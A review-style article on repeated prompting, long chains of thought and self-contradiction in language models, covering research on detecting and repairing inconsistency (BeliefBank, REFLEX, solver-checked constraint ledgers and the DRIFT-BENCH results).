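# Repeated prompting, contradictions and overthinking in language-model reasoning

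## What repeated prompting and long reasoning chains are

A language model is a computer program that continues text, for example by answering a question. Repeated prompting means asking for a better answer over several rounds while showing the model its earlier output, the constraints it has to respect, or comments on its work. A person does this by typing "are you sure?" into a chat window. Software does it automatically, often many times before a user sees anything. Many recent models also write long chains of reasoning before the final answer, going back over their own work without a second request. Both practices use extra computation to try to improve the answer, and they can fail in some of the same ways.

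The model works on tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. Software might split "unbelievable" into "un", "believe" and "able", to take the example in *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (2025). Given all the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these predictions:

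Pr(x₁, …, xₘ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₘ | x₁, …, xₘ₋₁)

To produce text, the software picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model on the longer sequence, repeating this until the model produces a token that means "stop". The model's input therefore includes what it has already written as well as the user's words.

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives the model, and a turn is one prompt together with the model's reply. The model keeps no memory from one turn to the next. A chat application makes it seem to remember by sending the earlier messages and replies again with each new message. These usually follow a system prompt, which gives standing instructions about the model's role and behaviour. The context is everything the model receives for one run, and the context window is the largest number of tokens it can receive, a hard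 limit of its architecture. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) also defines a smaller "effective" window, the length past which the reasoning becomes worse than the user will accept.

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Xiao and Zhu give the example of a word problem in which John is twice Mary's age, Mary will be 10 in three years, and the model must find John's current age. A model that answers immediately may give 20 by merely associating "twice" with "10". Writing out the steps gives Mary's age as 10 − 3 = 7 and John's as 14. At first, users prompted models to write these steps with phrases like "Let's think step by step". Reasoning models do so without being asked because their developers trained them to write a long chain of thought before answering. Early examples are OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. However, the chain is not a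 record of the model's computation. Xiao and Zhu point out that the model's internal activations may already fix the answer before it writes the steps that appear to lead to it, and that a nonsensical chain can still end in a correct answer.

### Four kinds of loop

Systems for repeated prompting differ mainly in what they show the model at each new turn.

The simplest version is a last-answer loop. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) built one that they call memoryless. After the first turn, the model receives only its own previous output and a short instruction, which can be general ("This solution can be better. Improve it.") or more specific ("Elaborate on each step with more detail"). The model does not see the original task again, so if it misread the question in its first answer, it can later check that answer only against whatever parts of the question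 the answer repeats.

Chat applications, by contrast, normally send the whole conversation. The follow-up can then be brief, such as "Check your solution above and correct any mistakes," because the task is still in the context. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) compare this full history, the usual default, with several reduced versions. One keeps only the latest exchange, another keeps the user's messages but replaces each reply with a one-sentence summary, and a third deletes all the history.

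A full history causes problems because it preserves mistakes along with the task. In one conversation that Huang and colleagues reproduce, a user asks for code that groups data with a technique called UMAP, and three turns later asks for a different technique, t-SNE. The model carries a setting from the UMAP code into the new code, where it causes a bug. When the earlier reply is removed from the context, the model writes the t-SNE code correctly. Huang and colleagues call this kind of carry-over "context pollution". It has more possible sources in agents, which are programs in which a model plans and acts over many steps. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) lists model-generated plans, reflections and interpretations of tool output as material that also fills up an agent's context.

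Either of these loops becomes self-correction when the model reviews its own answer with no outside information about whether it is right. Self-Refine was an early method of this kind. In the general scheme that Xiao and Zhu describe, the model produces an answer, something supplies feedback on it, and the model revises:

yₖ₊₁ = Refine(x, yₖ, Feedback(yₖ))

Here x is the problem and yₖ is the answer after k rounds. The same model can supply the feedback if it is given a separate prompt to look for errors or underdeveloped passages. Each round then takes more prompts and produces a written critique, but because the same model writes the answer and the critique, the same misconception can affect both.

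A ledger loop replaces the conversation transcript with a ledger, a running list of the constraints accepted so far. Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, uses one for schedules, seating plans and logic puzzles in which the user adds one to three constraints at every turn. After each reply, an extraction step picks out the new constraints, drops duplicates and adds the rest to the ledger, which then goes into the next prompt. Such a prompt might read: "Accepted so far: Bob is not on Tuesday. New: Carla is on Monday. Give a full schedule that respects every constraint." The model no longer has to find the accepted constraints in old replies, but it now depends on the extraction step, because a constraint garbled in the ledger will also be garbled in later prompts.

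In a checker loop, the new prompt includes a report from an external checker, which is a program or person outside the model that can tell whether an answer is right or breaks a rule. Kawada's checker includes Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of logical constraints can all be true at once. If they can't, the retry message lists the conflicting constraints and the turns they came from. A plain-language version would be "Repair required. 'Bob is not on Tuesday' (turn 1) and 'Bob is on Tuesday' (turn 3) cannot both hold. Return a revised schedule." *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) uses simpler checkers, including VAL, a program that validates plans, and a checker that simplifies arithmetic expressions for the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24.

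A report of this kind covers only what was tested. If a solver finds no conflict in the ledger, the ledger may still misstate what the user wanted. The schedule may also depart from the ledger, unless someone programmed a check for that too.

### Consistency and accuracy

A man forgets a dinner and goes to the cinema. He later tells his friends that he was on a train that left at six, that the journey takes three hours, and that he was home by eight. When one friend objects that the times don't fit, he says the train left at five. When another reminds him that he had mentioned leaving the office at half past five, he says that was on Monday. By the end of the evening his account no longer contradicts itself, but it is still false.

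Each objection removed a contradiction from his story without bringing it closer to what had happened, because the friends compared his statements only with one another. They would have learned more from a cinema ticket in his coat pocket than from another hour of questions.

A set of statements is consistent if they could all be true together in some possible situation, and contradictory if they could not. They are accurate only if they are true in the actual situation. A contradiction therefore proves that at least one statement is false, but not which one, and the absence of a contradiction proves little. Repairing a contradiction also involves choosing which statement to change. The man could have kept the six o'clock departure and moved his arrival to nine, and his story would have been just as consistent. Consistency gives no reason to prefer a true repair to a false one, or to expect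 that any of the repairs being considered is true.

For language models, accuracy usually has a narrower meaning, the share of test problems on which the final answer matches a reference answer. With N problems, where âᵢ is the model's answer to problem i and aᵢ* the reference answer, Xiao and Zhu write it as

Accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1(âᵢ = aᵢ*)

where 1(·) equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This measure ignores the working altogether. Faulty steps can land on the correct number by luck, a problem that Xiao and Zhu describe as the "right answer for the wrong reason". Some tasks have many right answers. Kawada counts any complete schedule as correct if it satisfies every constraint the user has given, so there accuracy is itself a kind of consistency, but with the user's real constraints and not with the model's record of them.

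A claim that an answer is consistent should specify what the answer is consistent with. Suppose a model writes "Mary is 10, so John is 20". The two halves of that sentence agree with each other and conflict only with the question, in which Mary turns 10 three years from now. A last-answer loop drops the question from the context, so the remaining text contains no conflict, even though John's age is still wrong.

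### One long chain and many turns

Suppose a model attempts a problem, the user writes "check this", and the model tries again. If the application sends the whole conversation, the model generates the second attempt from a sequence containing the problem, the first attempt and the user's request. Now suppose a reasoning model writes the same first attempt in its chain of thought, adds "wait, let me check this", and continues. It generates its second attempt from a nearly identical sequence, in which the model rather than the user wrote the request to check.

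A long chain of thought resembles repeated prompting because in both, the model reads its own text and continues from it. In ordinary generation, the model also cannot delete what it has written, so a wrong line stays in the context and any correction must come after it. An early mistake can therefore influence later steps in the chain, much as a bad reply influences the rest of a conversation.

Unlike repeated prompting, a reasoning chain receives no new user message partway through. Unless the model can call a tool, it gets no outside information during the chain, which makes the process closer to self-correction than to a checker loop. In repeated prompting, a person or program decides whether to ask again, whereas a chain runs until the model produces the tokens that end it or reaches a length limit. The context can also be shortened between turns. Huang and colleagues mention coding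 tools that discard old reasoning traces or summarise early turns, while a standard chain keeps all its steps in context. Some designs fall between the two. *InftyThink* (2025) breaks a long chain into rounds, each of which starts from a short summary of the reasoning so far.

Reasoning models also differ in their training. Developers produce them largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and a reward makes successful behaviour more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the reward for DeepSeek-R1 depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the output had the required format. For each problem, the training procedure samples a group of attempts and scores each one relative to the others. It does not grade individual steps, partly because the grader would itself be a model, and training against it can produce steps that score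 well without being correct. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) recounts that rewarding outcomes alone was enough to bring out backtracking and self-questioning. Phrases such as "wait, let me check this" in modern chains come largely from this kind of training.

The training signal for a long reasoning chain is coarse because the chain can run to thousands of tokens before any reward arrives. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) identifies this as an obstacle to credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps helped or hurt the result. If the reward is for correctness alone, it depends only on the final answer, so a chain can receive full reward even if half its steps did nothing, or no reward even if the right answer appeared halfway through. In a conversation, by contrast, a user or checker can object to a particular reply before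 the next one begins.

The example of the man on the imaginary train partly explains why contradictions can fall over repeated rounds without accuracy rising. A loop that only compares a model's statements with each other cannot check whether they are true. But the example does not explain how a model can have a correct list of constraints available and still return an answer that breaks one, or why asking again stops helping even when some of the answers are still wrong.

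The other question is why more reasoning in a single chain can add nothing or do harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, judges reasoning by whether the intermediate steps help the model reach a verifiable success, not by length. A step can be true without helping in this way. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) counts overthinking, in which redundant reasoning worsens performance, among the unintended effects of the same training that produces long chains and self-reflection.

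## How contradictions are detected and repaired

A contradiction can occur within one chain of thought, between the chain and the final answer, or between answers the model gives at different times. Its location determines which texts a detector has to compare.

*Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection* (Liu, Sanyal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a contradiction within a single chain of reasoning. A model was asked who "she" refers to in "The cleaner got mad at the farmer because she brought lots of dirt." It first wrote that the farmer had brought the dirt, then concluded that "she" was the cleaner. Models also correct their own mistakes partway through, so a reversal is not always a fault. In *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of reasoning from observations to explanations, the judge therefore flags a step only if a later step contradicts it and the model never acknowledges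 the conflict.

A chain of reasoning can also be sound and still disagree with the answer that follows it. In an illustration from *TrAC* (2026), the working of an algebra problem reaches x − 2 = 8, so x is 10, but the model returns 8. TrAC tests for this by appending "The final answer is" to the finished chain and having the model complete it again. The model now gives 10, and the disagreement suggests that the first answer was wrong. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) lists subtler mismatches, such as an answer that doesn't reflect considerations in the chain, or a chain with too little detail to have produced such a specific answer. An answer that matches its chain can still be wrong. *Beg to Differ* (2025) sorts replies by whether the answer is right and, separately, by whether the chain supports it, and one of its four categories is a wrong answer with full support.

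Reinforcement learning may make this kind of mismatch more common, and rewarding only the final answer does nothing to prevent it. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) reports that models that handle images and text gave answers that contradicted their own chains of thought more often after such training.

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) quotes a real exchange in which a question-answering system contradicted itself across separate answers. The system said that oxygen is colourless, then that it is blue. It named oxygen as the gas that plants produce, then said that the gas plants produce is green.

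Hoza (2025), in *Evaluating Reasoning in Large Language Models with a Modified Think-a-Number Game*, turned this into a test. The model thinks of a number between 100 and 1000, transforms it with simple arithmetic and gives only the result. It then answers yes/no questions about the number, and at the end reveals the number and the calculation. Unless the model has written the number down, nothing stores it between turns, and each reply only narrows the range of numbers the model can later reveal without contradicting itself.

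In Hoza's sample conversation, the result is 1560, and the model says that the first digit of its number is even, then reveals 390 × 4. The multiplication is correct, but 390 starts with an odd digit. A program that checked only the arithmetic would count this game as a success. Hoza's paper is not entirely clear about whether it should, because it describes success in one place as reproducing the result and in another as agreeing with all the earlier answers.

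Across four GPT models, Hoza scored an average of 27.9% of games as correct with a plain prompt and 45.5% with a prompt that also asked the model to imagine a different number or calculation. Some prompts did steadily worse as the number of questions increased, but Hoza found no sudden collapse up to nine questions, or eleven for GPT-3.5. The best prompt varied by model. Telling the model to reason silently gave the best score for GPT-4o (65%) and the worst for GPT-4o-mini (18%). Not every failed game contained a contradiction, because refusals and numbers revealed too early also counted as failures.

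### What the detectors miss

An entailment classifier is a model that predicts whether one piece of text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) uses one to compare the steps of a reasoning chain. Because the classifier compares only two steps at a time, it can miss a contradiction that involves three or more. Suppose a report on an office with two rooms states that Ann and Ben are in different rooms, that Ben and Cal are in different rooms, and that Ann and Cal are in different rooms. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that larger sets like this exist too. With ten people and nine rooms, there are 45 such statements, and any 44 of them can be true together, but not all 45.

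A second language model acting as judge can read the whole chain or the whole set. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to find self-contradictory reasoning in GPT-3.5's replies and measured its F1, a score that combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that it flags. Its best F1 on the set that people also judged was 52.2%, against 66.7% for four computer science students with the same instructions. The students' modest score suggests that the category is hard to apply. Liu and colleagues also tried a test like TrAC's, in which they removed the conclusion from the reasoning and asked for the answer again based on what remained. That scored only 20.8% on the same set, partly because circular reasoning leads back to the same answer. Two smaller models, one of them trained on the researchers' own labelled examples, did even worse, and fewer than one in ten of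 the cases they flagged were real.

Like GPT-4, some recent models have trouble noticing a conflict that nobody has pointed out. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave sixteen models with downloadable weights a series of if-then rules and asked what followed. Most models handled a consistent chain of 128 rules with few or no errors. In another condition, the chain had only five rules, but one premise contradicted a conclusion reached halfway through. The expected answer was "Indeterminate". The seven models tuned to answer directly almost never gave it, and usually followed the chain to "True". The nine reasoning models gave it in 7.5% to 72.5% of trials. The prompt did not say that "Indeterminate" was the label for conflicting premises, so a model could have noticed the conflict and still given a different answer. The study also tested no frontier models.

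Logic solvers have neither of these problems, and they can narrow a conflict down to a small group of formulas, known as an unsatisfiable core. But a language model usually has to translate ordinary sentences into formulas first. According to *From Errors to Proofs* (2026), this translation is nearly perfect for local constraints but breaks down on constraints that count across the whole problem. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, measured 91–95% accuracy for their extraction step. The remaining errors can make a solver report a conflict that isn't in the text or miss a real one.

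### BeliefBank and REFLEX

BeliefBank was an early system for repairing a model's answers by showing it what it had said before. Its authors count a model as believing a statement if it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true. The system works in four steps:

1. It asks the model yes/no questions about animals and plants, and stores each answer with the model's confidence in it.
2. It links the answers with rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "nothing is both a fish and a bird". People selected these rules from existing databases, and each rule has a weight.
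3. A solver looks for the cheapest set of changes. Breaking a rule costs its weight, and reversing an answer costs an amount based on the model's confidence.
4. When a new question arrives, the system puts three stored beliefs about the same animal or plant in front of it. The model had said that swallows have gills. With the reminder "Swallows are not fish", it said that they do not.

The measure of consistency is the share of applicable rules that the answers obey. For accuracy, Kassner and colleagues used F1 on the true statements, because most of the statements were false. After the last batch of questions, the results were:

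| Version of the system | Consistency (%) | Accuracy (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 72.5 | 69.3 |
| Reminders chosen at random from the topic | 72.3 | 77.8 |
| Reminders chosen for relevance | 81.0 | 79.5 |
| Solver only | 96.0 | 85.8 |
| Solver and relevant reminders | 97.0 | 86.6 |

Random reminders improved accuracy by more than eight points but did not change consistency. The solver improved both, which makes BeliefBank the best case for the view that removing contradictions makes a model more accurate. This evidence is limited because people wrote or checked the rules, which gave the system information from outside the model. The test also favoured answers that obeyed the rules, because its creators labelled some facts by hand and used the same rules to derive the rest.

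The order of the steps also mattered. In one variant, the system first collected the model's answers to all the questions, then asked each question again with the most relevant of those answers as reminders. Accuracy reached only 74.5%, less than when the system built up its store batch by batch, even though it could choose reminders for each question from all the other answers. These reminders were uncorrected, and a wrong reminder can cause another error. After seeing "A poodle is not a mammal", for example, the model no longer answered that a poodle is a dog.

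*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a system in which the model also supplies the rules. REFLEX turns each option of a multiple-choice question into a statement and asks the model for premises that would imply it. It then checks whether the model believes each premise and accepts the inference, and repeats the process for the premises. The resulting network averages over 350 statements per question and includes the negation of each statement. A solver then restores consistency by reversing beliefs or dropping rules, choosing the changes with the smallest total penalty.

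In one question, the model labeled the statement "heating ice leaves a puddle" as false. But it labeled "heating ice melts it" and "melting leaves a puddle" as true, and also accepted that these two statements together imply the first. The solver changed the first label to true, which gave the right answer.

Such corrections barely changed overall accuracy, because new errors roughly offset them. On three sets of science questions, consistency rose from 87.0% to 96.1%, from 88.2% to 95.9% and from 85.7% to 96.6%. Accuracy went from 79.4% to 79.9%, from 74.0% to 75.0% and from 80.2% to 80.0%. Of 50 wrong answers the researchers examined, about 30% involved a missing rule. For example, the system chose a lung over the liver when asked which organ a person cannot survive losing, because it had never generated the rule that people can live with one lung. Another 30% or so involved false beliefs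 that the solver failed to correct. BeliefBank and REFLEX used different models and questions, so their results are not directly comparable. But the source of the rules probably explains part of the difference, since a solver cannot use a fact that neither the model nor a person has supplied.

### Revising a text that contradicts itself

*Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to find and remove contradictions in ordinary prose, where no list of rules is available. A program first prompts a model to write a text, such as a short biography. For each sentence, it then prompts the model to write another sentence for the same place in the text and about the same fact. A model checks whether the two sentences contradict each other. If they do, a further prompt asks for a version of the original sentence without the disputed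 information. For example, if both sentences give a scientist's birth year as 1957, but one gives her birthplace as Canada and the other as the United States, the revised sentence can keep the year and leave out the country.

This method flagged 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences as contradictory. Revision removed up to 89.5% of the contradictions while keeping about 100% of the informative facts. Leaving out the disputed detail is safer than choosing between the two versions, because in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions both sentences were false. But the loop can only find errors that vary between the model's answers. If the model gives the same wrong birthplace every time, no contradiction appears and the error stays in the text.

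### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent research has moved from pairs of statements to whole sets. Salla and colleagues built 390 case files, each with several related questions that a model had to answer with "entailed", "contradicted" or "unknown". Their system translates each answer into logic and runs a solver on all the model's commitments so far. If they conflict, the system shows the model the unsatisfiable core, and the model proposes a repair, which can change the new answer, weaken it or withdraw an earlier one. Repairs that leave earlier answers unchanged take priority. Kawada's solver-checked ledger uses the same kind of feedback for a user's constraints.

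The share of question sets without a contradiction rose from 56% to 94%. Accuracy on the individual questions barely changed and was sometimes slightly lower than with an ordinary chain of thought. Models can avoid contradictions by answering "unknown" more often, but Salla and colleagues found the share of such answers stayed between 17% and 19%.

Their paper also explains why majority voting, a popular way of raising accuracy, does not guarantee consistency. The software samples several answers to each question and keeps the most common one. For example, a model might be asked whether Ann is in the office, whether Ben is, and whether both are. One sample is yes, yes, yes; another is yes, no, no; and a third is no, yes, no. Each sample is consistent, but the majority answers are that Ann is in, Ben is in, and they are not both in.

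For claims that are hard to translate into logic, He and colleagues use a language model as the judge but give it smaller tasks. If the model finds a set of claims inconsistent, their program splits the set and has the model test parts of it until a minimal conflict is isolated. The program then deletes just enough claims to break each conflict. On sets of claims from fact-checking data, this method preserved substantially more valid claims than having the model judge everything at once, which tended to remove too many.

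Other researchers have tried to build consistency into the model. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes LoCo-LMs, a method that trains a model so that its beliefs are more likely to satisfy a given set of logical rules.

*From Errors to Proofs* concludes that a good chain of thought is hard to beat on accuracy, at least on problems small enough for a solver to certify an answer. It argues for solvers because they provide guarantees. When the researchers prompted models directly, the models fabricated a feasible solution 21% of the time, whereas a solver can prove that none exists.

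### When consistency helps accuracy

Accuracy can also improve without a matching fall in contradictions. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 50 questions from WinoBias, a set of sentences about pronouns designed to expose gender stereotypes. Adding six worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy from 56% to 72%, but the share of replies with self-contradictory reasoning went from 28% to 32%. That increase is only two replies, so it is safest to treat it as no improvement. On a similar set, WinoGender, worked examples raised accuracy from 86% to 96% and cut the share of self-contradictory replies from 60% to 26%. Across all the models and datasets tested, higher accuracy generally went with fewer contradictions.

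The definition partly explains the odd WinoBias result. Liu and colleagues count a reply as self-contradictory if wrong reasoning leads to a right answer, but not if it leads to a wrong one. A reply with wrong reasoning can therefore start to count as self-contradictory just because its answer changes from wrong to right. In a larger sample of GPT-3.5's WinoBias replies, 67% to 80% of the flagged cases were circular arguments, which are bad reasoning but don't necessarily contain conflicting statements. Fewer than 1% had steps that contradicted each other.

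When Claude 3 Opus had to reason before answering the WinoBias questions, worked examples cut its rate of self-contradictory reasoning from 64% to 8%, but its accuracy fell from 90% to 86%.

A small example shows why the two measures can separate. Take three yes/no statements about an animal called Rex: A, "Rex is a poodle"; B, "Rex is a dog"; and C, "Rex is a cat". A implies B, and B and C cannot both be true. There are eight ways to answer, of which four are consistent:

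| A: poodle | B: dog | C: cat | What Rex would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | a poodle |
| no | yes | no | another kind of dog |
| no | no | yes | a cat |
| no | no | no | neither a dog nor a cat |

Only one row is true. Removing every contradiction rules out the other four combinations and still leaves three wrong answers.

If the model answers yes to all three statements, the only single change that makes its answers consistent is changing "Rex is a cat" to no. This raises the number of right answers from two to three if Rex is a poodle. If Rex is a cat, it lowers the number from one to zero, even though the answers become more consistent.

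Which of these is more likely depends on how often the model is wrong. Let e be the probability of an error on each statement, and assume that errors are independent and that the four rows are equally likely at the start. The probability of three yeses is then e(1 − e)² if Rex is a poodle, e²(1 − e) if he is another kind of dog, the same if he is a cat, and e³ if he is neither. These four terms add up to e, so the probability that the repair gives the true row is

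e(1 − e)² / e = (1 − e)²

The repair is right 81% of the time when the error rate is 10%, and 49% of the time when it is 30%. At an error rate of 50%, the repair is right 25% of the time, which is no better than picking one of the four rows at random.

Consistency helps when most of the linked beliefs are right, because the true ones can then outweigh a false one. BeliefBank's model accepted about 98% of the true statements, and its mistakes were mostly accepting false ones, such as "a pine is a vertebrate". That belief conflicted with "a pine is a plant". The solver dropped "vertebrate" because dropping "plant" would have created conflicts with "a pine is a tree" and several other beliefs.

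The calculation is too optimistic when errors are not independent, because false beliefs can support one another. One REFLEX question was which type of water reservoir could always provide fresh water. The model correctly rejected river deltas, but it also assigned high confidence to the false beliefs that a river delta is a kind of reservoir and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water. The solver therefore made the three beliefs consistent by reversing the correct one.

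## Why an answer can break constraints the model still has on record

The solvers in BeliefBank and REFLEX restored consistency by changing the model's beliefs. A system has less freedom to change a user's constraints. If someone says that Bob can't work on Tuesday, a scheduling assistant has to keep Bob off Tuesday, even if dropping that rule would make the schedule easier to fill. The assistant can also have every rule recorded correctly and still return a schedule that breaks one.

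Kawada calls this failure satisfiable drift and built a test, DRIFT-BENCH, that measures it separately from contradiction. A set of constraints is satisfiable if at least one schedule meets all of them, and unsatisfiable if none does. Write L for the ledger and A for the model's answer, treated as a list of further constraints such as "Bob is on Monday". Then:

- Contradiction: L is unsatisfiable.
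- Satisfiable drift: L is satisfiable, but L and A together are not.

Drift is also a contradiction in the ordinary sense, because the answer conflicts with the ledger. A program that checks only the ledger will miss it.

Accuracy still depends on the user's real constraints, which the ledger may misstate.

### The answer, extract, check and retry loop

Suppose Ana, Bob and Carla will each give a talk, one per day from Monday to Wednesday. The user's first message is "Bob is not on Tuesday." The system handles it in up to four steps:

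1. **Answer.** The model returns a full schedule: Bob on Monday, Ana on Tuesday, Carla on Wednesday.
2. **Extract.** A second prompt has the model turn the new message into formal constraints, with the schedule also in view. The software adds "Bob is not on Tuesday" to the ledger.
3. **Check.** The Z3 solver tests whether the ledger is satisfiable and whether the schedule fits it. Simpler checks confirm that the schedule is readable and leaves nobody out.
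4. **Retry.** If a check fails, the system sends the model a repair message and goes through the first three steps again, at most twice. Here every check passes, so the turn ends.

The user's second message is "Carla is on Monday." The model returns Carla on Monday, Bob on Tuesday and Ana on Wednesday. The ledger now has two constraints and is still satisfiable, because Ana could speak on Tuesday and Bob on Wednesday. But putting Bob on Tuesday breaks the earlier constraint. This is satisfiable drift, so the system asks for a new schedule. The model swaps Ana and Bob, and the turn ends.

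Next the user writes "Ana speaks before Bob," which the schedule already satisfies. Suppose the extraction step reverses the order and records "Bob speaks before Ana." With Carla on Monday, Bob would have to speak on Tuesday, which the first constraint rules out. No schedule fits this ledger, so the turn is a contradiction.

For a contradiction, the repair message includes a minimal unsatisfiable subset, which is a group of constraints that cannot all hold but could if any one were removed. In the example, it contains all three constraints. If the ledger also had "Ana is not on Monday", the subset would not include that constraint because it isn't part of the conflict. For drift, the message includes only the fact that the answer conflicts with the ledger, not which constraint it breaks.

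### The experiment

DRIFT-BENCH has 816 test problems, split equally between logic grids, schedules and seating plans. In the logic grids, the model has to give each of four people a colour, a pet and a profession. Conversations last four to ten turns. The problem generator accepts new constraints only if the Z3 solver finds that the whole set is still satisfiable, so the simulated user never makes an impossible request.

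Kawada ran four models with downloadable weights, two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Each model tried every problem with four methods: answering directly, writing a short chain of thought first, receiving the ledger in the prompt with no check on the answer, and using MUS-Repair, the full loop with retries. The table gives the percentage of turns with a correct answer.

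| Model | Direct | Chain of thought | Ledger, no check | MUS-Repair | Gain over best other method (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 27.9 | 25.2 | 30.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 38.2 | 6.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.8 | 50.4 | 53.7 | 68.7 | 15.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.1 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 62.7 | 8.7 |

MUS-Repair had the best overall score for every model. But it was also the only method that allowed another attempt after a failed check, and Kawada did not test retries with a plainer message. The gains may therefore come largely from checking answers and retrying the ones that fail.

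Seating plans were the hardest domain for all four models. Even with MUS-Repair, accuracy on them ranged from 12.1% to 38.7%, while gpt-oss-120b reached 87.2% on schedules. Moving one person at a table changes who sits next to whom in two places, so a local fix can easily break another constraint. The models also tended to fail on the same turns. Qwen3-8B failed on 95% of the turns that gpt-oss-20b failed on, but it failed on 70% of all turns, so much of that overlap would have occurred by chance.

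Compared with direct answers, listing the constraints in a ledger without checking the answer lowered accuracy by 3.0 points for the smallest model and 2.1 for the largest, but raised it by 2.5 and 1.9 points for the two in between. Kawada suggests that the ledger takes up prompt space that a small model needs for reasoning, while the largest model tracks constraints well enough without it. For Qwen3-32B, however, the ledger raised accuracy on schedules from 41.1% to 56.9% and lowered it on logic grids from 35.6% to 24.0%. The two kinds of problem end with similar numbers of constraints, so lack of space can't be the whole explanation.

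### Whether contradictions fell

Kawada's main conclusion is that after repair, models rarely contradict themselves but still forget earlier commitments. The figures behind it are these:

| Model | Alerts for an unsatisfiable ledger | Final errors with an unsatisfiable ledger | Final errors counted as drift | Drift as a share of final errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 0 | 3,970 | 100.0 |
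| Qwen3-32B | 212 | 66 | 3,438 | 98.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 1 | 1,774 | 99.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 2 | 2,115 | 99.9 |

The first column counts alerts at every check, including those after retries. Three of the models produced seven alerts in total over about 17,000 turns. Contradictions were rare for these models from the start, so the repair step had almost nothing to remove and almost never sent them a minimal unsatisfiable subset. The subsets therefore can't explain these models' gains.

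Only Qwen3-32B had enough contradictions to show whether repair works. Its 212 alerts came from 87 turns. The ledger became satisfiable again in 15 of those turns (17.2%) and stayed unsatisfiable to the end in the other 72. Kawada has no comparable logs for the other three methods, so the experiment cannot show that MUS-Repair led to fewer contradictions than they did.

Contradictions were rare because Kawada generated problems in which the user's real constraints are always satisfiable. The ledger can become unsatisfiable only if the extraction step records something the user did not say, so the alerts measure extraction mistakes more than any tendency of the model to contradict itself. Kawada attributes Qwen3-32B's higher count to "aggressive constraint extraction". Qwen3-32B still gave the right final answer on six of its 72 turns with an unsatisfiable ledger.

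The loop also cannot correct an old mistake in the ledger. Each retry starts from the ledger saved at the end of the previous turn and re-extracts only the current turn's constraints. Suppose the system misrecorded the user's first message as "Bob is on Tuesday", and the user now asks for Ana on Tuesday. The retry can re-read the request about Ana, but the false constraint about Bob remains and still conflicts with it. This may be why so few of the 87 turns recovered.

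### Extraction errors that look like drift

A wrong ledger can also be satisfiable, and then it affects what counts as drift. Suppose the user said "Carla is on Monday", and the answer fits the ledger in every other respect. Under Kawada's definitions, the possible outcomes include these:

| Ledger entry | Carla's day in the answer | Right answer? | Drift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla is on Monday | Wednesday | No | Yes |
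| None | Wednesday | No | No, because the answer fits the ledger |
| Carla is on Tuesday | Tuesday | No | No, because the answer fits the ledger |
| Carla is on Tuesday | Wednesday | No | Yes, although the ledger is wrong too |
| Carla is on Tuesday | Monday | Yes | Yes, so the system asks for a needless retry |

Only the first row matches Kawada's description of a model that breaks a commitment the system has recorded correctly. The fourth row counts as drift even though the model never had a correct ledger entry to follow. Kawada does not report how accurate the extraction step is, so readers cannot tell how common the fourth case is.

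Errors like those in the second and third rows should appear in Kawada's "Other" category, along with unreadable and incomplete answers. That category is empty for all four models, across more than 11,000 wrong turns. This is hard to reconcile with the logs for gpt-oss-20b, where the extraction step found no constraints at some point in 429 turns, and fewer than a quarter of those turns ended with a right answer. Kawada attributes the empty category to successful retries, which fixed such failures before they became final errors. Another possibility is that the drift count includes every wrong answer with a satisfiable ledger, whether or not the answer broke the ledger.

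Kawada's figures suggest that up to a tenth of gpt-oss-20b's drift errors may lack the evidence that defines drift. The alert for a conflict between answer and ledger occurred on 2,402 of the model's turns, and a third of those turns ended with a right answer. That leaves about 1,600 wrong turns, but Kawada counts 1,774 as drift. This rough estimate assumes that the 2,402 turns include every one on which the alert occurred. The same calculation for gpt-oss-120b gives about 8%. Drift would still be by far the most common error, but its share would be closer to 90% than 100%.

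### The decline over turns

Even with MUS-Repair, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 93% at turn one to 40% at turn ten, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 72% to 6%. The model has to satisfy every constraint given so far, so the problem gets harder each turn.

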